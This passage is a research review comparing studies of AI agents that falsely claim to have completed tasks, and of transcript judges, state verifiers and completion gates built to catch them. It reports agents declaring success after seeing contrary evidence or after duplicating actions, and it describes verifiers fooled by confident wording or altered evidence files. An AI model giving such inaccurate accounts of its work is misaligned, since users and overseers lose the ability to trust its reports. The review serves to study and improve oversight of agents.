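Barres and colleagues designed the telecom tasks so that a run passes if the phone and account end in the right condition. The version Yang and Shi used also checks the agent's actions in 7 of its 50 telecom tasks. In the airline tasks, the grader compares the whole database with one expected result and may also require the agent to have told the customer certain facts. An airline agent can therefore fail in more ways even when it did what it said it did.

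*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of agent tests, describes one such run. A customer asked to cancel two reservations and wanted to know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered $708. The grader failed the run because its expected total, $1,628, included the flights the customer was cancelling. If the agent ended by saying that it had successfully cancelled the reservations, Advani's method would record that true statement as a false claim.

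Sometimes the policy has no single correct reading. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) identifies seven airline tasks in which a competent agent could defend an action that the grader rejects. For example, one rule forbids changes to basic economy flights and another lets passengers upgrade their cabin, but the policy doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade and then change the flight. An agent that does this and reports it accurately may still fail the task.

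Those seven tasks accounted for 53 of the 305 airline failures (17%) across the three models Cao tested. If the share was the same in Advani's data, and if all of those failures were labeled as false claims, removing them would lower the airline rate from 45% to about 34%. The second assumption is generous, because many of the agents in these tasks refused to act and would have ended by admitting that they had not completed the task.

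Other errors in the answer key may add to the problem. Sierra's announcement of the benchmark's next version, *𝜏³-Bench*, reports corrections to tasks in all three domains, and Cao counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Advani's runs come from the tau2-bench leaderboard, so their grades probably don't reflect these corrections.

Retail is again a better choice than airline for comparing telecom with just one of the older domains. Cao found no retail tasks affected by an ambiguous policy, because the retail tools reject most actions that the policy forbids. The high rate of false claims in retail must therefore have another explanation.

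### Mistakes by the simulated customer

The customer is a language model too, and it makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent.

| Domain | Conversations reviewed | With a customer error | With an error that made the task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

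These errors could produce apparent false claims. If a simulated airline customer forgets to mention a condition, the agent may carry out the request as stated and report it accurately, yet fail the task. If the rates in the table held in Advani's data, 13% of airline runs would have contained an error that made success impossible. That is more than the 9.8% that ended in a false claim, so the published figures don't rule out that customer errors caused a large share of the false claims. They are very unlikely to have caused all of them, because some runs with customer errors must have ended in a refusal or a hand-off, and the leaderboard runs may have had a better simulated customer.

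It is more doubtful that such errors explain the gap. They were about twice as common in airline and retail as in telecom, but so were failures in Advani's data, and the rates imply that a little over half of the failures in each domain involved a customer error. To produce the gap, the errors would have to lead to different closing messages in different domains. This is plausible, since an agent can still report a finished transaction when the customer forgets a condition, whereas the phone still doesn't work when the customer neglects to change a setting. The comparison is rough, because the telecom sample had only three task-breaking errors.

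Small changes to the instructions can also affect telecom scores in particular. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark, examines another test environment, SEATau, whose instructions tell the simulated customer to call its tools and not merely describe the actions. *J-tau* suggests that this and related instructions probably explain why agents score higher on telecom there. If the customer describes a repair without performing it, the phone stays unchanged and the agent can't tell.

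Advani's rates for airline and retail, the domains without customer tools, may also be higher than they would be with human customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the customer's role on the original airline and retail tasks. The models were too cooperative, and tended to change course quietly after an agent's error where people would object. A real customer can't see the airline's database either, but might ask for a confirmation number before hanging up.

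### One domain, and the author's own caution

Advani declines to infer a cause because there was only one dual-control domain, with 15 false claims, and proposes further study in several such domains. In the introduction, however, Advani writes that dual-control settings "suppress false success by an order of magnitude", a causal claim that the data do not support.

Having only one domain is a more serious limitation than having only 15 cases. A thousand more telecom runs would make the telecom rate more precise, but all of them would still involve phone repair, customers with precise acceptance tests, and the same grading method. A second dual-control domain built around transactions would be much more informative.

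Later work has not supplied a cleaner comparison that counts false claims. *J-tau*, from October 2026, still describes telecom as the only domain in which the customer has tools. Sierra's newer version of the benchmark adds voice conversations and a banking domain, where the best model succeeded on about 25% of tasks. Its announcement reports success rates but not counts of false claims. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations across the three original domains and sorted the failures by type. Their categories cover the agent's actions, such as making a forbidden change or making no change, but not what the agent told the customer. They have released the conversations, so another researcher could label the closing messages.

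### The same repairs without a customer

The closest existing control is the no-user mode of tau2-bench. It uses the same telecom tasks but removes the customer and gives the agent every tool, including those that operate the phone. A written ticket describes the problem. For John Smith's phone, the agent reads the network status, turns off airplane mode, checks the SIM card, reseats it and stops.

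This mode removes the customer but keeps the type of task and the condition that the grader checks, which are two of the largest differences between telecom and the other domains. If dual control keeps false claims rare, they should become more common in this mode. If they stay near 3% of failures, the repair tasks themselves would be a better explanation.

Barres and colleagues ran the comparison but measured only the success rate. It was 18 percentage points higher without a customer for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Sierra's *𝜏²-bench* announcement presents the difference as evidence that guiding another person through a task is hard. The result doesn't show whether false claims became more or less common.

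Existing records would not easily settle the question. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page has recorded results, including the original telecom comparisons, but scores each one only as correct or incorrect. Advani's phrase lists would also be of little use, because the agent has nobody to address when there is no user. In the no-user run that Barres and colleagues print, the agent ends with a stop signal and no closing message. A new experiment would have to ask the agent for a final status, as AppWorld does, and use the same form whether or not a customer is present.

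Even then, removing the customer would change more than one thing. The agent would read the phone directly instead of relying on someone else's description. The ticket also includes the success criterion, which only the customer has at the start in the ordinary mode. Both differences should make false claims less likely in the no-user mode, much as a more explicit prompt did in Orzechowski and colleagues' file-copying task. A high rate in the no-user mode would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the customer's presence matters, while a low rate would be harder to interpret.

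The opposite change would keep the airline and retail tasks but let the customer look up the booking or order. Barres and colleagues say they have not yet investigated how to extend customer tools to those domains. They wanted to make the simulated customer more reliable, but the same change would show whether an agent is less likely to falsely claim to have issued a refund when the customer can check.

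## Verifiers that judge finished runs

A verifier that starts after the agent has stopped can catch false completion claims but can't prevent them. Even a correct rejection can come too late, because it doesn't reverse a refund the agent has issued or restore an order it has cancelled.

Judging finished runs lets researchers compare several verifiers on the same stored runs. If one catches more false claims than another, differences in the agent's work can't be the reason. Researchers can also change one thing about the verifier at a time, such as whether it reads the agent's closing message or opens the application's database.

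### Transcript judges and confident wording

Advani gave 295 stored conversations from tau2-bench to five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and asked each model whether the agent had completed the task. Each model also output a confidence level, which Advani turned into a score for how likely the agent was to have failed.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false completion claim gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful run. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every false claim above every success scores 1.

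The highest score for any judge with any prompt was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when it read the conversation without the agent's closing message. With the closing message, it scored 0.576, while GPT-4o and o3-mini scored slightly below 0.5. Sonnet scored only 0.632 when the prompt added the benchmark's task specification, which the agents never had.

Advani attributes the poor scores to confident wording, which the judges treated as a sign of completion. Three of the judges gave runs with completion phrases failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on average, than runs with admissions or hand-offs. The gap shows that the judges responded to wording, but this was partly sensible because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure.

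Removing the agent's words is a better test of the explanation. Without the closing message, four of the five judges improved, by 0.004 to 0.076, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. When Advani also removed everything else the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool outputs, the judges scored between 0.479 and 0.605. Judges that never saw the agent's confident wording still did little better than guessing, so the wording can explain only part of the problem. Tool outputs may also make it hard to notice which of a customer's conditions the agent missed.

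Advani reports a similar failure on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.537. That score is a poor measure of the judges, because the test set contained 100 false claims, 100 honest failures and no successful runs. A perfect judge of task completion would have rejected all 200 runs with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

### A classifier that has learned the vocabulary

A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. Advani trained classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs in false claims and successful runs. The main version reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from the training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes about four seconds.

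The classifier cannot access the database, so it must rely on words that tend to accompany false claims. Some of those words probably identify the domain. Telecom runs made up 44% of the successful runs but only 2% of the false claims. A rule that rated every telecom run as safe and all other runs as equally suspicious would score about 0.71 without any information about whether a particular task succeeded.

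Consistent with this, the score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one version's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. The classifier scored 0.834 on the set of runs used to test the judges, which Advani balanced roughly across domains, so the domain is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

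Advani also says that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If reviewers look at the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false claims and the judge finds 13%. However, the published rates imply that false claims made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, reviewing a tenth of the runs can find at most 22% of the false claims, so the judge's 13% is much less poor than it looks. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix of runs, so 0.64 against 0.83 is a fairer comparison.

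Even then, the classifier is only useful for choosing runs to review, because half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting were successful. Confident wording can also affect its verdicts. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, 20% to 25% of verdicts changed for both the classifiers and the judges.

### The agent's own model as verifier

In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a verifier with even less to read. After the grader had scored a finished tau2-bench run, they made a fresh call to the model that had acted as the agent. The call contained at most the last eight messages between agent and customer, each cut to 300 characters. The verifier couldn't query the database, and its verdict never reached the agent.

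Six models produced 229 retail runs with this verifier:

| | Wrong runs | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 137 | 92 |
| Rejected by the verifier | 83 (61%) | 16 (17%) |
| Not counted as completion claims | 6 | 0 |
| Accepted | 48 | 76 |

The zero in the table is an assumption, because the published counts don't give the number of correct runs that ended abnormally.

The verifier cut false passes (wrong runs that the system accepted as complete) from 57.2% to 21.0% of all runs. It cost less than one cent per run and blocked about five wrong results for every correct one.

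Of the 124 runs the verifier accepted, 48 (39%) were wrong, which is still a serious problem for anyone relying on an accepted result. Without the verifier, the error rate would have been 59% (131 of 223). The 21.0% figure is lower because its denominator includes the 99 runs that the verifier rejected.

Zhang, Xu and Chen also had a separate set of runs without a verifier, in which 58.3% were false passes, 37.3 percentage points more than in the verified set. When they cancelled every rejection in the verified set and counted again, false passes there rose to 57.2%. The verifier's rejections therefore accounted for 36.2 points of the difference. The other 1.1 points were present before the verifier ran and probably reflect chance.

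False passes can also become rarer for reasons unrelated to the verifier's accuracy. In a fuller setup with planning, memory and repair, false passes made up 18.3% of 142 runs, but the verifier rejected only 38 of 91 wrong runs (42%). By subtraction, about 27 other wrong runs never ended normally, so they couldn't count as false passes.

In a small pilot on airline tasks, the verifier caught the same share of wrong runs, 25 of 41 (61%), but it also rejected seven of the 17 correct ones (41%). One possible reason is that many airline tasks should end in a refusal, which can look like unfinished work to a verifier that reads only the last few messages. Chance could also have contributed, since the 17 correct runs came from six tasks.

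### Why the two studies seem to disagree

A verifier that rejects 61% of wrong runs and 17% of correct ones has an AUROC of about 0.72. Advani's best judge scored lower, at 0.64, even though it read almost the whole conversation. The scores most likely differ because the verifiers in the two studies had to find different kinds of failure.

In Advani's main test, every failed run ended with a completion phrase and no admission of failure. Zhang, Xu and Chen ignored the wording and counted a completion claim whenever the agent or the customer ended the conversation normally, even if the agent had said it couldn't help and the customer then said goodbye. Some of Claude Haiku's retail runs without a verifier ended at the first reply. A verifier that reads the final messages should catch many such runs easily, but few people would call them false completion claims.

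If the newer study had the same mix of failures as in Advani's retail figures, its 131 wrong runs that ended normally would include about 62 false claims, 37 honest failures and 32 ambiguous cases. If the verifier rejected all of the honest and ambiguous failures, only 14 of its 83 correct rejections would be false claims. It would have caught 23% of the false claims, barely more than the 17% of correct runs that it rejected. If it instead rejected all of the honest failures and equal shares of the other two groups, it would have caught about half of the false claims.

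The real mix may have been different, because the agents in the newer study completed about 40% of their retail tasks, compared with 78% in Advani's data, and weaker agents may fail in more obvious ways. Labelling the closing messages of the 137 wrong runs would show how many of the rejections caught a false claim.

### The same images in a fresh context

Transcript judges depend heavily on what the agent wrote. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that looked at camera images instead. The agents controlled simulated robot arms in tasks such as building a chain of dominoes, and could end an attempt with a "done" or "give up" command.

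Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, ended 82.1% of its failed attempts with a completion claim. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. False claims made up 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra in a fresh context. It received the instruction, a hint, and the last images the agent had received from each camera before stopping. It had no new evidence and couldn't move the robot or the cameras.

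| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the judge rejected | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| True claims that the judge rejected | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| False claims made without another look at the scene | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The false-rejection rates are low partly because Bai and colleagues kept only 23 of the 30 tasks for this analysis. In six of the excluded tasks, such as playing a tune, the last images often can't show whether the robot succeeded, and the judge had rejected many true completions. The seventh was folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed. A user who needed verdicts on all 30 tasks would see more false rejections.

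The Codex result is still good evidence that a fresh judgement can help, since the agent and the judge were the same model and the agent had already received every image. The judge reversed four-fifths of the false claims and almost none of the true ones. Repeating an unreliable judgement would also reverse some mistakes by chance, but it would reverse many correct answers too.

The judge, however, only had to answer one question about a few images, while the agent also had to control a robot and decide what to do next. In one domino task, Codex wrote that a blue domino had fallen during handling, but ended the attempt with the "done" command. The judge looked at the same scene and rejected the claim because the fallen domino broke the chain. Codex had described the fault accurately, so better perception wouldn't have helped. Asking Codex directly whether the chain was complete might have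 been enough to catch the error, even within the same session.

### Checks on single actions

Bai and colleagues also tried giving agents feedback during the run. A program used the robot's state and camera measurements to check whether each grasp or placement had worked. In one version it reported failures to the agent, and in another it also retried the action automatically. Each version ran 60 times with Claude Code. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

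| Version | Failed attempts | False completion claims | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Report failed actions | 16 | 13 | 81.2% |
| Report and retry | 20 | 15 | 75.0% |

The share of failures that ended in a false claim fell with each step, but the number of false claims hardly changed and was highest in the version with retries. The share still fell in that version because more attempts failed, including more that ended without a claim. Only two of 32 retries recovered a failed grasp. Each version had too few attempts for any of these differences to be reliable.

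The main problem seems to be that a successful grasp is weak evidence that the whole task is done, since a robot can grasp and place every block successfully and still build the wrong house. The program's accuracy seems to be less of a problem, as it agreed with human labels in 88.6% of cases (97.3% for grasps and 80.0% for placements).

### Looking inside the application

A screenshot often can't show whether an app has saved a change. *VeriCUA* describes a verifier for phone and desktop tasks that examines the application, including installed packages, folders and database structures, before writing a list of requirements for the task. It then checks each requirement using the screen, stored files or database queries, and can abstain if the evidence is inconclusive.

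In one case, a user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler verifiers accepted the run. The exploring verifier read the phone's media store, found the extra clips and rejected the claim.

The table compares the three verifiers on finished runs in a phone benchmark (AndroidWorld), a desktop benchmark (OSWorld) and a set of scientific applications (ScienceBoard). All three verifiers used the same model. One judged only the final screenshot, and another wrote a checking script for each task and ran it once.

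| Environment | Verifier | Wrong runs accepted | Correct runs not accepted | Accepted runs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| AndroidWorld | Exploring verifier | 8% | 12% | 9% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 28% | 25% | 32% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| OSWorld | Exploring verifier | 14% | 29% | 20% |
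| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 22% | 28% | 49% |
| ScienceBoard | Exploring verifier | 5% | 40% | 23% |

The exploring verifier accepted far fewer wrong runs in every environment and rejected about 80% of the agents' false completion reports. Some of this advantage arises because it left 18% to 30% of runs undecided, which the scores count as rejections. On OSWorld and ScienceBoard, it accepted fewer correct runs than the generated script did. However, about 18 of its 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were correct runs that the benchmark's grader had mistakenly marked as failures.

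*VeriCUA* doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from exploring the application first. The generated script lacked the results of that exploration, but it also had no record of the phone's state before the task and couldn't run a second check if the first was inconclusive.

In a separate test on 74 AndroidWorld runs, the researchers compared the full verifier with a version that could inspect only the screen. The screen-only version accepted 19 of the 33 correct runs, and the full version accepted 29. Each wrongly accepted three of the 41 failed runs. Access to files and databases therefore reduced false rejections without changing the number of false acceptances. The size of this gain may depend on the verifier's rules, which normally count a requirement as met only if there is a stored record of it. Under those rules, a screen-only verifier would have to leave many correct runs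 undecided.

### Adding the record of the run

The final state can be right even if the agent skipped a step the user required, and it may contain a figure the agent invented. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a verifier that can query both the final state and the record of the run. One model gathers evidence and proposes factual claims. A separate check compares each claim with its source, and the verdict can be based only on claims that pass.

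Sauron judges individual requirements, so its scores don't directly measure how many false completion claims it would catch. In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report. The agent says it has updated the report. The saved report lists $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent retrieved during the run shows $1,832.48. A verifier that read only the report would have no reason to doubt the total.

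Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 requirements from 100 runs by a personal assistant, using human verdicts as the standard. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged requirements that were unmet with the share of unmet requirements that the verifier flagged. A perfect verifier scores 1. Sauron scored 0.96, and Gandalf, the verifier from *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, scored 0.92 with access to the state but not the record. A judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

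These verifiers differ in many ways, so a test that changes only Sauron is more informative. On a smaller set of 860 requirements, removing Sauron's access to the record lowered its F1 by 0.15. Removing the step that compares claims with their sources lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Losing the record may have less effect in ordinary use, because the set included planted faults, and many of the faults in that collection were visible only in the record.

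Sanayei and colleagues did not run the opposite test, in which Sauron keeps the record but loses access to the state. The closest evidence comes from runs with planted faults that they call silent write failures, in which an agent's action leaves the environment unchanged. This is much like the missing airline refund. They compared 49 faulty runs with 49 clean versions and subtracted the share of clean runs that each verifier flagged from the share of faulty ones:

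| Verifier | Evidence | Score on silent write failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and record | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | State before and after the run | 1.00 |
| Gandalf with the record added | State and record | -0.10 |
| Autorubric with the record added | Record only | -0.20 |

Autorubric's score is what we would expect if only the state contains evidence of the fault. Gandalf had access to the state as well and still flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. A verifier may therefore fail to use the right evidence even when it has access to it. The same researchers designed both Sauron and the faults, so other verifiers might do better on faults that occur naturally.

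### Altered evidence files

Verifiers may also receive evidence from another program instead of querying the environment themselves. They then need to judge whether that evidence is sound. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) studied this problem in computer networks, where an agent may be able to see only the router it controls.

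One system collects readings from the relevant routers after a change and puts them in an evidence file. It then uses fixed rules to check that each reading comes from the right router and is newer than the last configuration change. In 45 replayed runs, it accepted all 32 working networks and rejected all 13 failed ones. A verifier given only the agents' commands and their immediate results accepted none of the 45, so it made no false acceptances but would have been useless for deciding when work was complete.

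In another test, Zhang, Huang and Qiu took six sound evidence files and made four altered copies of each. The alterations were:

- an outdated snapshot of the network;
- output from a command that wasn't on the approved list;
- a reading that a later reading contradicted;
- a monitoring summary presented as a router's own output.

Two model verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all six valid files and all 24 altered ones. Both gave the same verdicts on all three attempts, so repeating the check or adding a second model would not have exposed the problem. A set of fixed rules accepted the six valid files and rejected all 24 altered ones.

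The researchers wrote these rules for exactly these four defects, so the contrast is limited evidence about rules in general. The rules would probably miss a fifth kind of defect, while a model might notice it. When someone can describe a defect in advance, though, a fixed rule is clearly the safer choice.

The networks worked in all 24 cases the models accepted, because the evidence files came from tasks that had succeeded and the researchers altered only the evidence. The models failed to notice that the altered files no longer soundly supported a true claim. The same mistake would be dangerous after a real failure. In a related test, the researchers broke the network but left the old readings in place. A verifier that judged only the content accepted all nine of these files, while the rules on source and age rejected them.

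### Fresh context, evidence and the power to act

Bai and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a fresh context, but their judge also had a narrower question and a shorter input than the agent. To separate these effects, researchers could pause the agent just before it finishes and ask it the judge's question about the same images. If the agent caught most of its own false claims, the direct question would explain most of the judge's advantage. Researchers could also give the fresh judge the agent's full record. If the judge then caught fewer false claims, either the agent's reasoning would be misleading it or the longer input would be making the decisive image harder to find.

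The retail verifier used by Zhang, Xu and Chen had a fresh context too, and it was the same model as the agent. But it had much less evidence than the agent, and the researchers inferred the agent's claim from how the conversation ended. The agent gave no explicit verdict to compare with the verifier's, so we can't tell from the result what the fresh context contributed.

*VeriCUA* and Sanayei and colleagues varied what a separate verifier could inspect, and in both cases more access made it more accurate. But neither gave the extra evidence to the agent itself. An agent that queried the right database table before finishing might have caught the same errors without a separate verifier. Orzechowski and colleagues compared five acceptance policies on the same file-copying runs, but the policies changed both the kind of verifier and the evidence, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent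 with the same evidence would still need a separate verifier.

None of the verifiers in these finished-run tests could freely operate the environment. The *VeriCUA* verifier comes closest because it chooses its own queries, but it can use only the read commands on a fixed list. The software also compares the inspected data before and after each check. *AJ-Bench* compared judges with and without tools, which changed both their access to the environment and their ability to use it.

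When no stored value shows whether the agent completed the task, a verifier might need to check the work by logging in with a new password, sending a test message or reopening a saved document. These actions can also damage the work.

Researchers could measure the benefit of letting a verifier operate the apps without putting real work at risk. On AndroidWorld, *VeriCUA*'s software saves the phone's state at the end of each run and can restore it in about 15 seconds. Researchers could give one copy to a verifier that may only read and another to the same model with permission to operate the apps. Any difference in their verdicts would come from that permission, and both copies could be discarded afterwards.

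## Holding a claim until a check of the live system passes

If a verifier runs before anyone receives the agent's report, the system can hold back a false claim instead of correcting it later. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a gate in which the agent may propose that a task is complete, but a read-only verifier decides whether to accept the proposal. Doubtful cases count as refusals. Of 1,800 checks with a known outcome, 1,791 ended in success. This is little evidence of the gate's value, and Nguyen and Tran state that they can't determine from their records how many tasks succeeded or whether gated runs did better than ungated ones.

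Orzechowski and colleagues adopted this pattern and tested it on a live storage service with seven models from five families. Their verifier queries the service itself, whereas the retail verifier that Zhang, Xu and Chen tested read only a few closing messages.

### One copying task from start to finish

The service, Onedata, joins independently run storage sites into one system. A change at one site takes time to reach the others, even when every component is working. In the copying task, a user asks the agent to copy a file to a second site and confirm that it arrived. Before the agent sees the request, an operator fills in a template that sets the condition for success. The second site must hold all 4,096 bytes of the file within 30 seconds.

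The agent has five tools, which let it start the copy and inspect the files, and it can use them for up to eight rounds. Meanwhile, a separate program reads the file's size at the target every three seconds. It ignores the service's own status messages, and its readings never enter the agent's context. The program reaches one of three verdicts:

- fulfilled, if any reading up to the deadline meets the condition;
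- violated, if the program could read the state but never saw the condition met;
- undetermined, if too few readings worked to decide.

Some models gave the site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and returned no error, but the file never reached the target. If an agent then reports success, the claim is false and the gate withholds it.

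Next, the program looks for a cause. In this example it finds no valid copy command for the right target, so the system restarts the agent with the correct identifier and opens a new 30-second window. If the agent had issued a valid command in time, the system would have waited and read the state again. The system keeps the missed deadline on record even if the copy arrives later. It stops recovery after three cycles or about 120 seconds, and marks the task "unverified" if it still hasn't met the condition.

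The diagnosis is less reliable than the verdict. It matched the researchers' blinded judgement in 28 of the 39 failures (72%) that occurred without a deliberate fault. A wrong diagnosis can waste time, but it can't release a false claim, because the system checks the state again after every recovery step.

### Five acceptance policies on the same runs

Orzechowski and colleagues first ran the agents without a gate and applied five acceptance policies to the same records to find out what a gate would have stopped. Each set of runs had 56, eight per model. In one set, they slowed transfers to the target site by 35 seconds, so no copy could arrive before the deadline even though every call succeeded.

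| Policy | Copying: failures accepted (of 23) | Copying: successes not accepted (of 33) | Slowed copying: failures accepted (of 56) | Deletion: failures accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No alarm from calls or service health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One state reading when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| State readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

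The last row is zero by definition.

In the ordinary copying runs, the agents claimed completion 45 times, and 21 of those claims (47%) were false. In another nine runs, the copy arrived in time but the agent never reported completion, so relying on its report would also have led to rejecting good work. Health monitoring did worst when the transfers were slow. It accepted 47 of the 56 failures because nothing had broken and there was usually no alarm.

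The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted no failures in either ordinary set. For deletion, it also accepted none of the 40 successes, so it did no better than a rule that rejects every claim. It accepted 13 successes for copying, so it could tell at least some successes from failures there.

A single reading of the state was wrong in one of 56 copying runs, so nearly all of the improvement over the agent's own report came from reading the right value once. Polling until the deadline added almost nothing for copying but changed nine verdicts for deletion.

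### What the agents had already read

The agents could have taken that reading themselves, and most took one of some kind. Before 20 of the 21 false copying claims, the agent had used its tools to check the result:

- in six cases, it saw nothing at the target and reported success anyway;
- in five, it took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival, while the target held zero bytes;
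- in five, the copy did arrive, but after the deadline;
- in four, it read the total size of the parent directory and mistook it for the size of the file.

In the remaining case, the agent didn't check. The agent also took a reading after the delete command before making each of the 12 false deletion claims.

Access to the live state was not enough for these agents. In nine of the copying cases they chose the wrong signal. A condition fixed in advance would prevent this, because someone has already decided what to read. In six they had evidence against the claim and disregarded it, which a program that compares two numbers can't do.

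The five late copies missed a 30-second deadline that the ordinary prompt didn't mention. A user who only wanted the file copied would probably call those five reports true, which leaves 16 false claims.

### When the verifier looks

The choice of deadline affects the number of failures too. Orzechowski and colleagues rescored the 56 ordinary copying runs with other limits, and their figures imply the following arrivals:

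| Deadline | Copies that had arrived |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 |
| 20 seconds | 15 |
| 25 seconds | 24 |
| 30 seconds (used in the study) | 33 |
| 35 seconds | 35 |
| 40 seconds | 36 |

With a deadline five seconds shorter, there would have been nine more failures. But 19 copies never arrived while the program was watching, because the agent had issued no copy command or had aimed it at the wrong place. Those runs fail at any of these deadlines. (The other four failures arrived late, one fewer than the five late copies among the false claims. The study doesn't explain the difference.)

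The deletion results are harder to interpret. A deletion counts as complete only when the file's path is gone and no site holds any of its data. One reading that meets this condition before the deadline is enough for a verdict of fulfilled, so it is odd that a single reading accepted nine runs that the full series of readings rejected. Those nine readings may have come after the deadline, which would mean the agent deleted the file, but late. Or they may have covered only part of the condition, such as the missing path, while a site still held the data. That would be much worse for a user who needed the file erased, but the published results don't show which happened.

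A verifier can also check too early. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out that it may query a copy of the database that hasn't yet received the change, conclude that the action failed and trigger a needless retry. Such a retry is usually harmless if the action is a file copy, but not if it is a payment. The paper's verifier can therefore return "unknown" as well as true or false.

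Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, varied the timing directly in a simulation of services such as billing, email and software deployment. The agent's request times out but takes effect later. If the agent retries, a program holds the retry until a set time after the original request, then reads the state and lets the retry through only if the effect is still missing. The table shows how often four models, taken together, completed the task without repeating any action.

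| Wait before checking | Request takes effect after 90 seconds | Request takes effect after 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 36% |
| 1 minute | 43% | 42% |
| 2 minutes | 99% | not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 67% |
| 15 minutes | not tested | 71% |
| 1 hour | not tested | 84% |

Where the delay was fixed, waiting two minutes instead of one raised success from 43% to 99%. The models, tasks and type of reading stayed the same, so this comparison is much better evidence that timing matters than the contrast between copying and deletion. It also shows that a longer wait is a good remedy only if someone knows how long the service can take.

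Jiapeng Li proves a general version of this. Suppose a request times out at time t₀, and an agent's policy always completes the task within a further time T if the request was lost. The policy must then resend the request by t₀ + T. Now suppose the request wasn't lost and will take effect after a delay δ, and changes can take up to λ to become visible. If δ is greater than T + λ, every reading before the resend looks the same as it would if the request had been lost, so the policy resends and the action happens twice. More careful reading can't prevent this unless δ has a known limit.

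The more dependable fix is to have the service ignore repeated requests, which it can detect if each request carries a unique key. When keys were available for every action and software attached them automatically, the success rate under the variable delays was 94% and the average run took 1.5 simulated minutes. Waiting an hour before each check gave a success rate of 84% and an average run time of almost 50 simulated minutes.

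The agents seldom noticed that they had repeated an action. In Jiapeng Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs contained at least one repeated action, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. These reports were false because the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once.

A check that can't detect a pending request may even do harm. After faults that left a request's outcome unclear, the stronger models duplicated about 30% of the actions that they could look up but that the service didn't protect against repeats. They duplicated 13% of the actions that they couldn't look up, for which they usually asked a simulated human operator who always knew the truth. Real operators may be less helpful, so the size of this difference is specific to the simulation.

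In another comparison, the software told GPT-6 Sol that it would verify the state before any identical retry. For requests still in progress, the model then asked the operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Jiapeng Li attributes both changes to the announcement, which is plausible, but the software changed other things at the same time, and removing the announcement made no difference for the two models tested without it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will be more careful if it knows a check is coming.

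### With the gate switched on

Orzechowski and colleagues then ran the storage tasks again and let the verdict decide whether to release each claim.

| | Ordinary copying | Slowed copying |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 56 | 56 |
| Released after the first attempt | 27 | 0 |
| Released after recovery | 29 | 53 |
| Ended as unverified | 0 | 3 |
| Released, then contradicted by later readings | 0 | 0 |

In total, the gate released claims in 109 of 112 copying runs, and the other three ended with an explicit statement that completion was unverified. It also released claims in all 50 deletion runs, and again nothing later contradicted them. Six more deletion runs had been planned, but the file wasn't in place at both sites before the agent was due to start.

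Only 27 of the 109 released copying claims met the original deadline. Among the others, waiting and reading again was enough for 13 of the 29 recoveries in the ordinary runs and 39 of the 53 in the slowed runs. The rest required restarting the agent.

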